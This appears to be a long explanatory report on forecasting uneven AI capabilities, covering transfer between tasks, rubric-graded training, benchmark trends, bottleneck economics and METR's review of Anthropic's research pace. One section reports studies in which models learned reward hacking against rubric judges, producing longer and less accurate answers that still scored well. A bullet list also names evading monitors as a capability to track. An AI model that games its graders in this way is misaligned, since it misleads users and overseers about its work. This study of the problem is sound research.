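| Take a network that adds perfectly and train it once on prediction alone | Correct on only 2 to 13 of 128 test boards |

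In these comparisons the training data stayed the same, so gaps in the data can't explain the differences. A network can have the right information and fail to use it, receive it in a hard-to-use form, or lose it in later training. The loss in later training is the most interesting result for real systems, since developers also train large models in stages. Even networks with perfect totals sometimes failed, and Tsiokos could not explain all the errors.

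There are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to large language models. The networks had about 40,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while those models have billions. The networks also used an older design and learned only one artificial task, and Tsiokos trained just three copies under each condition. A large model learns many overlapping tasks, so it might keep an ability that one task doesn't use because another requires it. Tsiokos, who also developed the theory that inspired the design, says larger systems have yet to be tested.

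The study is also about unevenness within a single task. It could help explain why a model handles most questions about short journeys but tells someone to walk to a car wash. It offers almost no explanation of why mathematics has advanced faster than event planning.

### Does skill spread to work that nobody can check?

If training on checkable tasks also improved judgement, taste and planning, the differences between fields might shrink without anyone having to build a check for each. This would affect how much alignment research AI can take over. Cotra and Narayanan agree that whether this happens is one of the best tests of their disagreement. Narayanan says that strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks would count heavily against his speed limit.

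*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which copies of the same small model, with 4 billion parameters, were each trained on 5,000 prompts. Only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward varied. Some copies trained on problems with known answers and were scored by an automatic checker. Others trained on conversation and were scored by a reward model that had learned from human preferences and never saw a correct answer. The last two columns of the table show how often an AI judge preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model.

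| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics first, then conversation | 83.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 80.3% |

Yin and colleagues emphasise that the gains in conversation from training on checkable tasks level off. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests. Yet training on mathematics alone produced 45% of the improvement that conversation training achieved on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. Transfer was even stronger in the other direction, with conversation training nearly matching mathematics training on mathematics.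 Most of the gain in mathematics therefore did not require an automatic check, though the check still helped on the hardest contest problems.

In these results, training probably brought out existing skills more than it created new ones. Training on just 1,000 conversation prompts raised the programming score from 58.5% to 83.5%, and a model can't have learned that much programming from casual conversation. The leading companies' training runs are far longer, and the models in this study answered in a single turn without extended reasoning. Conversing pleasantly is also a very different skill from judging which research idea to drop.

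Developers can also try to make uncheckable work checkable. They write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects", and have a second model judge whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this approach, cites work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics did better than using either alone.

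The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the job well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models re-mark the answers. With the weak judge, the three markers unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria in medicine early in training, and 65% by the end. The weak judge would give credit for half of a two-part requirement, or for a point the answer only implied. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

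A better judge did not solve the problem. The three markers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material.

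*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that rubric scores drift away from an independent measure of quality. It reduces this drift by hiding randomly selected criteria at each step, so the model can't rely on a fixed template. *Judging the Judges* (2026) shows that two judges applying the same rubric can produce different models. In Lean, by contrast, everyone who runs the kernel on the same proof gets the same answer.

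Mahmoud and colleagues used small, old models and also used AI systems as the final markers, so the size of the effect at a leading company is unknown. Developers there can use better judges and keep revising their rubrics. Performance on METR's hard-to-score tasks did improve over the past year, although that could reflect either transfer or direct training with rubrics. Overall, the evidence suggests that skill partly spreads to uncheckable work, and that rubrics help until the model learns their weaknesses. AI should therefore keep improving in uncheckable fields, though probably more slowly and with results that look better than they are.

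### A checklist

The causes can be turned into seven questions about a task. The table shows scores on each question for proving theorems in Lean and planning a conference, with 0 for "no", 1 for "partly" and 2 for "yes". The scores are illustrative judgements.

| Question | Theorem proving | Planning a conference |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program check the result cheaply? | 2: the kernel does it | 0: nobody knows until it is over, and opinions differ |
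| Are there enough good data, or can the model make its own? | 2: it can keep every proof that passes | 1: many guides, few records of what worked |
| Is the context written down? | 2: definitions and earlier results are in a library | 1: budgets are, the host's tastes often aren't |
| Are mistakes cheap and reversible? | 2: a failed proof costs almost nothing | 1: a draft is free, a lost deposit isn't |
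| Is the task free of adversaries? | 2: yes | 1: suppliers negotiate in their own interest |
| Can AI do it without a body? | 2: yes | 1: someone should walk through the venue |
| Are developers training for it? | 2: several are | 1: office skills in general, probably not this |
| Total | 14 | 6 |

The ranking matches what has happened, but the totals don't mean that theorem proving should improve 14/6 times as fast. Adding the scores assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Karpathy instead multiplies his four factors, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. Conference planning would then score zero, which seems too low given how much a model can already help with it.

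Scoring each part of the job separately gives a better answer. Assigning speakers to rooms without clashes is easy to check and requires no physical action, so it would score about 12. Choosing speakers the audience will enjoy would score much lower. Toner's summer-camp problem divides in the same way, since a program can check that the weeks don't overlap but not whether the child will be happy.

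### Where the checklist would have misled

The same questions can be applied to tasks whose outcome is already known.

| Task | Check | Data | Context | Errors | Adversaries | Body | Developers | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, 2020 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 | GPT-3 was unreliable |
| Fluent writing, 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | GPT-3 did well |
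| Reading clocks, 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 | Far below people |
| City driving, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 | Fewer injury crashes than people |
| Household robots, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12% success |

The checklist wrongly ranks arithmetic above writing for 2020. Language models then learned almost entirely by predicting text, so their progress depended heavily on the supply of text and hardly at all on whether answers could be checked automatically. The checklist's questions suit the training methods of 2025 and 2026, but Karpathy's comparison with the 1980s implies that they will go out of date, because the best predictor has already changed once, from what people could specify to what they could verify.

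Driving and household robots get the same total on the checklist but have had very different results. They differ most in data, which suggests giving the question about data more weight for physical work. But two cases are too few to set a weight, and adjusting the weights to fit every past case may produce a checklist that can't predict new ones.

In the clock example, six of the seven answers pointed to rapid progress, but the answer to the last question was apparently enough to prevent it. A low score on that question can also change faster than a low score on any other, since a company could decide tomorrow to train on clock faces but could not decide to make the results of a business strategy visible within a day. An analyst should answer the question using evidence such as job advertisements, purchases of training data and the benchmarks in product announcements, and should write the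 answer down before looking at how well the models do, so that their results don't influence it.

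## Forecasting which abilities come next

The checklist can suggest which of two fields will advance faster, but it gives no dates. Planners deciding what to build next year need at least rough ones. Forecasters get dates by extending trends, asking experts, or writing scenarios (detailed stories of how events might unfold).

| Method | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Extend each field's trend | Scores over several years on comparable tests | The test changes or models saturate it, or whatever drove the trend runs out |
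| Score fields on the causes of progress | Evidence about checks, data and what developers are training | Training methods change, and the scores give an order but no dates |
| Ask experts for milestone dates | Precisely worded milestones and many respondents | Answers depend on the wording, and experts share blind spots |
| Write a scenario | A chain of dated steps that someone can check | One late step delays everything after it, and a vivid story seems likelier than it is |

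### How the methods have done

Extrapolating from past trends has the best forecasting record, provided the forecaster picks the right period to extrapolate from. In March 2025 the leading time horizon was about an hour. METR's headline doubling time of seven months would have put it at about seven hours by November 2026, while the four-month doubling time that METR thought possible for 2024 would have put it at 32 hours. The actual figure was 27 hours, though it was measured on newer tasks.

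More data did not settle which doubling time forecasters should use. When METR re-estimated its horizons in January 2026, the trend since 2019 still had a doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months, because averaging over the whole period obscured the recent acceleration. Some forecasters then expected progress to slow during 2026, once companies had used up the easy gains from scaling up reinforcement learning. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no sign of that slowdown.

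Researchers answering surveys have done worse, and their mistakes about order are more instructive than their mistakes about dates. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The typical forecast was that a robot would match a shop worker at folding laundry by the early 2020s. AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest, around 2050, and would routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals around 2060.

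Mathematics came first by a wide margin. Mowshowitz reported that Claude, working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, whereas household robots succeeded at only 12% of real tasks in that year's AI Index. The comparison is not exact, since the 2060 milestone also required AI to choose which theorems to prove, and the 12% covers many chores besides laundry. But the researchers seem to have ranked the tasks by how hard people find them, and the jagged frontier makes that method unreliable.

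The wording of a survey question also strongly affects the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later survey by Grace and colleagues, covered 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same odds on machines being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two dates should have been close. Planners should therefore not take a date from a single question, though surveys are still useful for showing where experts disagree and for forecasting in fields with no test scores to extrapolate.

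The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made some predictions precise enough to check. It predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, the main test of computer use, by the middle of 2025. The best system had reached 60.8% by early August and 69.9% by early October. Its prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was further off, as the best models scored about 75% that summer.

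*AI 2027* has so far predicted the order of new abilities better than the surveys have. In its scenario, AI masters coding before AI research, and robots transform the physical economy last. Coding is now well ahead of research judgement and household work. The scenario's central milestones are still to come, with a superhuman coder predicted for March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher a few months later. Naam found that its horizon forecast was more than 100 times too high for real work, which is a reason to doubt those dates but has little bearing on the order.

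### Computer use as a test case

METR's estimate that computer use trailed software by about two years is one of the few published forecasts about the gap between two fields. We can check it against OSWorld, which gives an agent short tasks on a real desktop. Each task takes a person about two minutes, and people complete 72.36% of them.

Enterprise DNA (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, gives the best score as roughly 12% in 2024 and 66.3% in 2026. The second figure was already out of date when it appeared in April 2026, because Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists a best score of 69.9% in October 2025. The leaderboard's dates also don't fit some accounts that describe the rise as one year's progress. An agent passed the human level in December 2025 with 72.6%, by making ten attempts at each task and choosing between them. Single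 models first passed it without such help in April 2026. By August the best single model had reached 86.0%, and the best agent system 90.2%.

Success on two-minute tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle a day's work, so XLANG Lab and its collaborators built *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a guide, collecting receipts from an email account and a bank, finding the employee's details in an old report, and responding to a new email that changes the claim halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks but fully completed 20.6% of the longer ones.

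That length makes the new test unusually convenient for checking METR's forecast. If the computer-use horizon was two minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months, it would pass 1.6 hours in early 2027. METR's success curve, with its typical slope, also predicts the scores before then. The observed scores after June come from Steel.dev, which collects published results.

| Date | Predicted horizon | Predicted completion of a 1.6-hour task | Best observed on OSWorld 2.0 |
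|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 27 minutes | 25% | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Autumn 2026 (October) | 54 minutes | 38% | 32.0% (Muse Spark 1.3); 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1, on modified tasks) |
| February 2027 | 1 hour 48 minutes | 52% | |

The forecast was right to within a few months. Applied in reverse, the same curve converts the autumn scores to a horizon of about 40 to 65 minutes, close to software's horizon in March 2025. Computer use therefore lags software by a little over a year and a half. METR wrote in 2025 that it could not tell whether fields with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Computer use has improved since then but has not caught up. Software's horizon is now 25 to 40 times longer, compared with 40 to 100 times in 2025, but the estimates are too rough to show whether the gap has narrowed.

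The match is good on average but poor when tasks are separated by length. A model with a 27-minute horizon should finish about half of all half-hour tasks, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished only 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. None of the models whose results *OSWorld 2.0* breaks down by length finished any task longer than 163 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports that tasks people consider easy often remained hard for agents.

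The reasons for failure had changed too. In 2025 METR suspected that inaccurate mouse clicks were to blame. By June 2026 agents could click well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. A forecast that treated "computer use" as a single ability would not have shown that fixing one weakness would expose another.

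Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the latest score, 89.3% for November 2026, on part of OSWorld 2.1, an updated version of the test. This is a partial score, based on the checkpoints the agent passed within each task, and should not be compared with the human score of 72% on the short test. Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 while fully completing 41.7% of the tasks. It then scored 83.5% on OSWorld 2.1, so at least some of the apparent rise between versions comes from changes in the test.

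Progress depended on developers working deliberately on this weakness. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called computer use "a particularly important part" of what was new. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, described moving from training for it "aspirationally" to providing value every day. The trend predicted the date well partly because companies kept paying for progress, and a forecaster could not assume they would do the same for reading clocks.

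### Will the weak spots fill in?

Whether a planner can wait for better AI depends on how long the unevenness lasts. The view that it will soon disappear is expressed most clearly in a chart from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. As Toner describes it, the chart shows the computing power behind successive models and labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high school student. The line then continues straight up to an automated AI researcher.

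GPT-4's abilities were uneven, as its failure on the BCG consultants' spreadsheet showed. The chart's human-age labels imply that models improve evenly, because a child who reaches high school level in one subject is usually near it in others. A stronger version of the argument doesn't need human ages. It holds that if AI can do AI research, it can find out why it is bad at something and fix it, so its other abilities would catch up once it could do that research.

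Toner argues that AI may keep getting better while still doing badly at important things. She doesn't think this makes AI weak or the near future uneventful, and she accepts that AI could eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. She objects to skipping to the end of the trend and ignoring what happens before then, including the order in which abilities arrive. In ChinaTalk's interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she added that lasting unevenness would make an automated researcher less likely to produce ten years of progress in six months. She isn't certain that the unevenness will last, but she says people in AI take the possibility too lightly.

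The best evidence in 2026 for weak spots filling in is how quickly specific ones have gone. ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Anthropic's figures show several large gains between Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 17.9% | 41.3% |
| Simulated robotics | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Automated business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% |
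| Reading charts | 44.8% | 73.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 65.6% | 74.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial score | 83.5% | 89.3% |

The weakest areas improved the most. Across the 11 percentage scores that Anthropic gives for both Fable models, the standard deviation fell from 19 points to 14. Some of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since a score of 83.5% has little room to rise, but the spread also shrinks when the scores are converted to log-odds, which have no ceiling. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and without a human baseline for each test, the scores do not show that the models' profile of abilities became more like a human's. The robot tests were also simulated, so mistakes caused no physical damage.

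The same models provide evidence that weak spots persist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Yet it fell well short on Epoch AI's everyday tasks, and Hong found that the two newer models at the top of Epoch's general capability index did too. If greater general capability were enough to fix weak spots, those two models should have been the first to benefit.

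*On Jaggedness* (Coey, May 2026) argues that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps rising while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere. Coey concludes that when AI's worst performance matches people's, its average will be far above theirs, so waiting for the last silly mistake to disappear is "closer to the opposite of caution".

Coey also doubts that scientific judgement will be the last ability AI acquires. Human evolution presumably favoured it, as it favoured recognising faces and understanding other people, and AI has steadily improved at those. He can imagine a model that reproduces Einstein's discoveries of 1905 but is still worse than the best human at selling business software. The argument is speculative, and models showed poor research judgement in the shadow evaluations in mid-2026. But it is a useful warning against assuming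 that research will be automated last.

Both positions may be impossible to refute. People who build benchmarks look for things AI can't do, so there will nearly always be a new failure to support Toner's view. Anyone who expects weak spots to disappear can reply that the next model will succeed. A fair test needs a list of tasks that AI does badly, fixed in advance, and a date for retesting them.

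| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Better general models fill in weak spots | Models keep improving on general indices for a year, but tasks on the fixed list that developers did not target barely move |
| Automated AI research fills them in | AI does most of the research at a leading company and progress there speeds up, but the listed weaknesses last as long as earlier ones did |
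| Strengths and weaknesses persist | Most of the list falls within a few months, including untargeted tasks, or one model can take over office jobs at many organisations without anyone adapting it to each |

The second row matters most and contains the main disagreement between the two sides, but nobody can check it yet. If AI still lacks an ability that AI research needs, such as knowing when to abandon an idea, that weakness will slow the automated research that is supposed to remove it. If research can do without such abilities, or people can supply them, AI research could be automated anyway and the missing abilities developed later.

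Progress so far suggests that individual weaknesses are short-lived but that unevenness persists. Agents went from far below people to above them on short computer-use tasks, then scored 20.6% on the next test. METR likewise expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Planners should therefore not rely on any particular digital weakness lasting more than about two years, though weaknesses in physical work may last longer. They should still expect gaps of a year or two between related abilities.

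### Writing a forecast that someone can act on

Each milestone in a forecast needs a test, a threshold and a rule for settling disputes, such as those over whose results count. Without these, a forecast like "AI will be good at coding before it is good at judgement" is probably true but useless, because nobody could tell when it had happened. Once the milestones are defined, the forecaster ranks them by median date and gives each one a range wide enough to contain the true date eight times out of ten.

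The forecast below illustrates the format, as of December 2026. The first two medians come from trends, and the others are judgements.

| Milestone | Median date | 80% range | Chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fully complete half of OSWorld 2.0 under the official settings | February 2027 | November 2026 to August 2027 | 97% |
| METR measures a 50% horizon of 100 hours on checkable tasks | July 2027 | April to December 2027 | 90% |
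| A model meets Epoch AI's employee standard on half its tasks | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 to 2030 | 40% |
| Robots succeed at half of real household tasks | 2030 | 2028 to 2036 | 8% |

The first range starts before the forecast date because Anthropic's table gives only a partial score for Fable 5.2, which may already pass. The second median assumes the recent pace continues, so that going from 27 to 100 hours, or 1.9 doublings, takes seven to eight months. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months it would take 13 months, so the range extends to the end of the year. Where there is no trend, the checklist helps set the range. The range for robots is wide because developers have little data for training them and because of how differently driving turned out.

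Decisions about safety often depend less on these dates than on which of two abilities comes first. The pairs to watch are those where the wrong order would do serious harm:

- finding security holes, and getting fixes installed on the systems that have them;
- helping someone design a dangerous pathogen, and detecting an outbreak or producing a vaccine;
- doing the engineering of AI research, and judging whether safety research is sound;
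- hiding bad behaviour from a monitor, and building a monitor that catches it.

A forecaster can calculate the chance of each order from the two dates. If ability A has the earlier median, d months before B, and the uncertainties are roughly bell-shaped with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, then

chance that A comes first = Φ(d ÷ √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value and ρ is the correlation between the two dates. Suppose AI will master research engineering in June 2027, give or take four months, and the judging of safety research in December 2027, give or take eight. If the dates are independent, engineering comes first with a probability of 75%, and there is a 25% chance that it leads by more than a year.

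But the dates are not independent, because a fast year for AI would bring both forward. With a correlation of 0.7, the chance that engineering comes first rises to 84%, while the chance of a lead longer than a year falls to 16%. Forecasters can therefore be fairly sure of the order even when they are unsure of both dates. Treating the dates as independent understates that confidence and exaggerates the risk of a very long gap. These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs whenever two abilities share a strong common cause.

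A forecast should still include a pair of abilities whose order is nearly certain, because it may require a lot of preparation. Pairs deserve the most research when the odds of which ability comes first are close, or when extra effort on the protective ability could change those odds.

Forecasts of this kind go out of date quickly. At the current pace, time horizons grow seven- to tenfold in a year but less than double in three months, so a quarterly review seems about right. Some events should prompt an earlier one, including a major model release, a new version of a test, or a developer announcing that it is training for an ability it had neglected. At each review, the forecaster should keep the old forecasts and score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.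 Lower is better. A 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A forecaster who can't average below 0.25 when predicting which of two abilities will come first should not use those predictions to set priorities.

Each entry should also name the decision it affects and the result that would trigger that decision. For example, a security team could start trials of unattended agents, and assume that attackers are doing the same, once agents fully complete a tenth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people more than 163 minutes.

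## Working out what uneven abilities do to a whole process

An AI ability can arrive when forecasters expect it and still change very little, because most projects depend on many abilities at once. Suppose a vaccine takes four months to design and 20 months to test. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the project takes 20.4 months instead of 24, less than a 1.2-fold speed-up. Now suppose only one design in five passes testing, and developers test designs one after another. If AI raises the pass rate to two in five, the expected wait for a working vaccine halves, even if design takes just as long as before. These numbers are invented, but they show why planners need to know what limits a process before predicting how a new ability will affect it.

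### How much one faster step helps

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become.

| Share of the work that gets faster | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
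| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the other 10% takes up more than half of the total time. Improving AI on the 90% can then never quite double the overall speed, but handing some of the other 10% to AI helps a lot.

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the project keeps the same mix of work. People often change the mix when one kind of work becomes faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, a project with a fixed amount of code would go 1.8 times faster. But engineers can also use the faster coding to try more ideas. In a standard economic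 model where code and everything else matter equally, and extra code partly makes up for a shortage of the rest, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The difference between 1.8 and 2.8 depends on how useful the extra code is, which counting lines doesn't measure.

### Weak links and O-rings

Reliability works differently from speed. If a process has ten steps that must all go right, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 46% of the time, although the average reliability per step is almost the same. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise the overall success rate to only 50%, while bringing the bad step up to 99% would raise it to 90%.

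A quick, reliable check can help make up for the weak step if the step can be retried. If someone can tell at once whether the step has worked, and can try it up to four times, its success rate rises from 50% to 94%, and that of the whole process rises to 86%. A weak ability therefore does the most damage in a step that allows only one attempt.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this multiplication and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In O-ring production, one poor step can spoil the product, and improving a step is worth more when the other steps are good. Not all work is like this. The table compares two imaginary four-step systems with the same average quality, one with 0.7 on every step and one with 0.9 on three steps and 0.1 on the last.

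| What decides the outcome | Smooth system | Jagged system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best step | 0.7 | 0.9 | Many attempts at one proof, with a checker |
| The average | 0.7 | 0.7 | A batch of unrelated small jobs |
| All steps multiplied | 0.24 | 0.07 | A rocket launch |
| The worst step | 0.7 | 0.1 | The security of a building with four doors |

Economists call the last two kinds of work weak-link production. A jagged system does worst at this work because every part must succeed, and best at work where one brilliant result is enough. This difference may explain why AI can settle famous mathematical conjectures before it can reliably file an expense claim.

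People can do the steps that AI does poorly, and whether they gain from this depends mostly on demand and on how rare their skill is. Suppose AI does nine steps of the ten-step process and a person does the last. If AI's reliability on each of its steps rises from 95% to 99%, the chance that good human work ends in a good product rises from 63% to 91%, so that work is worth about 45% more. But employers may need fewer people. In a firm of ten people who each spend 90% of their time on steps that AI takes over, one person could now handle all the old orders. If lower prices bring in ten times as many orders, all ten keep their jobs, but if orders only double, eight lose theirs.

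Workers also lose if the remaining step is easy to learn, because everyone displaced from the other nine can compete to do it. Even when pay does rise, the gain may not last, since developers would want to automate a well-paid bottleneck next. Someone whose pay has risen for years because AI does all the other steps could lose most of it after a single model release.

### Users who can't see the weak spots

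So far the weak step has been easy to see. But the consultants in the BCG experiment did not know where GPT-4 was weak, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* works out how much harm that ignorance does. In it, Gans represents tasks as points on a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps.

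He compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between two and eight metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A person who considers anything over six metres unsafe would be right to stay off, even though the engineer's average is below that limit. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Doubling the number of supports makes the bridge safer by cutting the spans to one and four metres, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. In the model, scaling up an AI system similarly reduces its errors without changing how unevenly they are spread.

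When the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, the average gap around a user's task is twice that, and the average error (the expected squared error) is 1/(3λ). Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − (error ÷ q), where q is the error at which the user would do just as well without it. A high q means low stakes or easy checking. Everything then depends on one ratio:

R = q ÷ average error = 3λq

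A "blind" user, who can't tell good answers from bad, must use the AI for everything or nothing, and should adopt it only if R is at least 1. A "calibrated" user knows the expected error on each task and skips the bad ones. Putting numbers into Gans's formulas gives the following values per task, where 1 is the value of a perfect AI:

| R | Blind user | Calibrated user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (does not adopt) | 0.18 |
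| 1 | 0 (indifferent) | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Doubling the AI's coverage from R = 0.5 to R = 1 does not help the blind user. Knowing where the AI is reliable helps most when the average user is about undecided on whether to adopt it, and hardly at all once the AI is good enough to use for everything. High-stakes work has a low q and therefore a low R, so a tool that flags doubtful answers could help more there than a better model.

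The model is purely theoretical. Its known points are also equally dense everywhere, whereas Gans notes that real systems probably have regions that stay hard even at large scale. The inspection paradox misleads only people who rely on a test that covers well-known areas too heavily. A benchmark drawn at random from a user's own tasks would measure the error that user experiences.

A manager who doesn't know which step an AI does badly can assign human help to the wrong one. Suppose an AI carries out a ten-step process but fails half the time on step seven, and the manager has one expert who does any step correctly 95% of the time. Giving step seven to the expert raises the success rate of the whole process from 46% to 87%. Giving the expert one of the other nine steps instead would lower it slightly from 46%, because the AI is already more reliable than the expert on those steps.

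### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research matters most here because it affects every other field. The best evidence about how much AI is already speeding it up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets and staff surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

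In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. The conclusions did depend on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

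METR concludes that, in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The index's problem with units also affects all these figures.

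METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that share applies to the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The 80% figure is the hardest number in the report to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. The public evidence is mainly that the pace picked up at about the time Claude became able to code alone for hours, and that staff say AI has sped them up a great deal. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up isn't the whole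 company's.

There are other explanations for at least some of the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that nobody credited coding agents then. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same one-off gain, arriving a year later. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, calls this the strongest objection. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the early Mythos Preview model, quotes Anthropic as saying that human research produced the gains the company could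 identify in that model.

METR partly agrees. It says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and claims only that AI is the main reason the pace is still high a year later. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the benchmark scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. That is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't help outsiders much because they can't inspect the rest. On the public evidence, a real acceleration seems likely and a doubling seems plausible, while the 80% share seems to be a well-informed guess.

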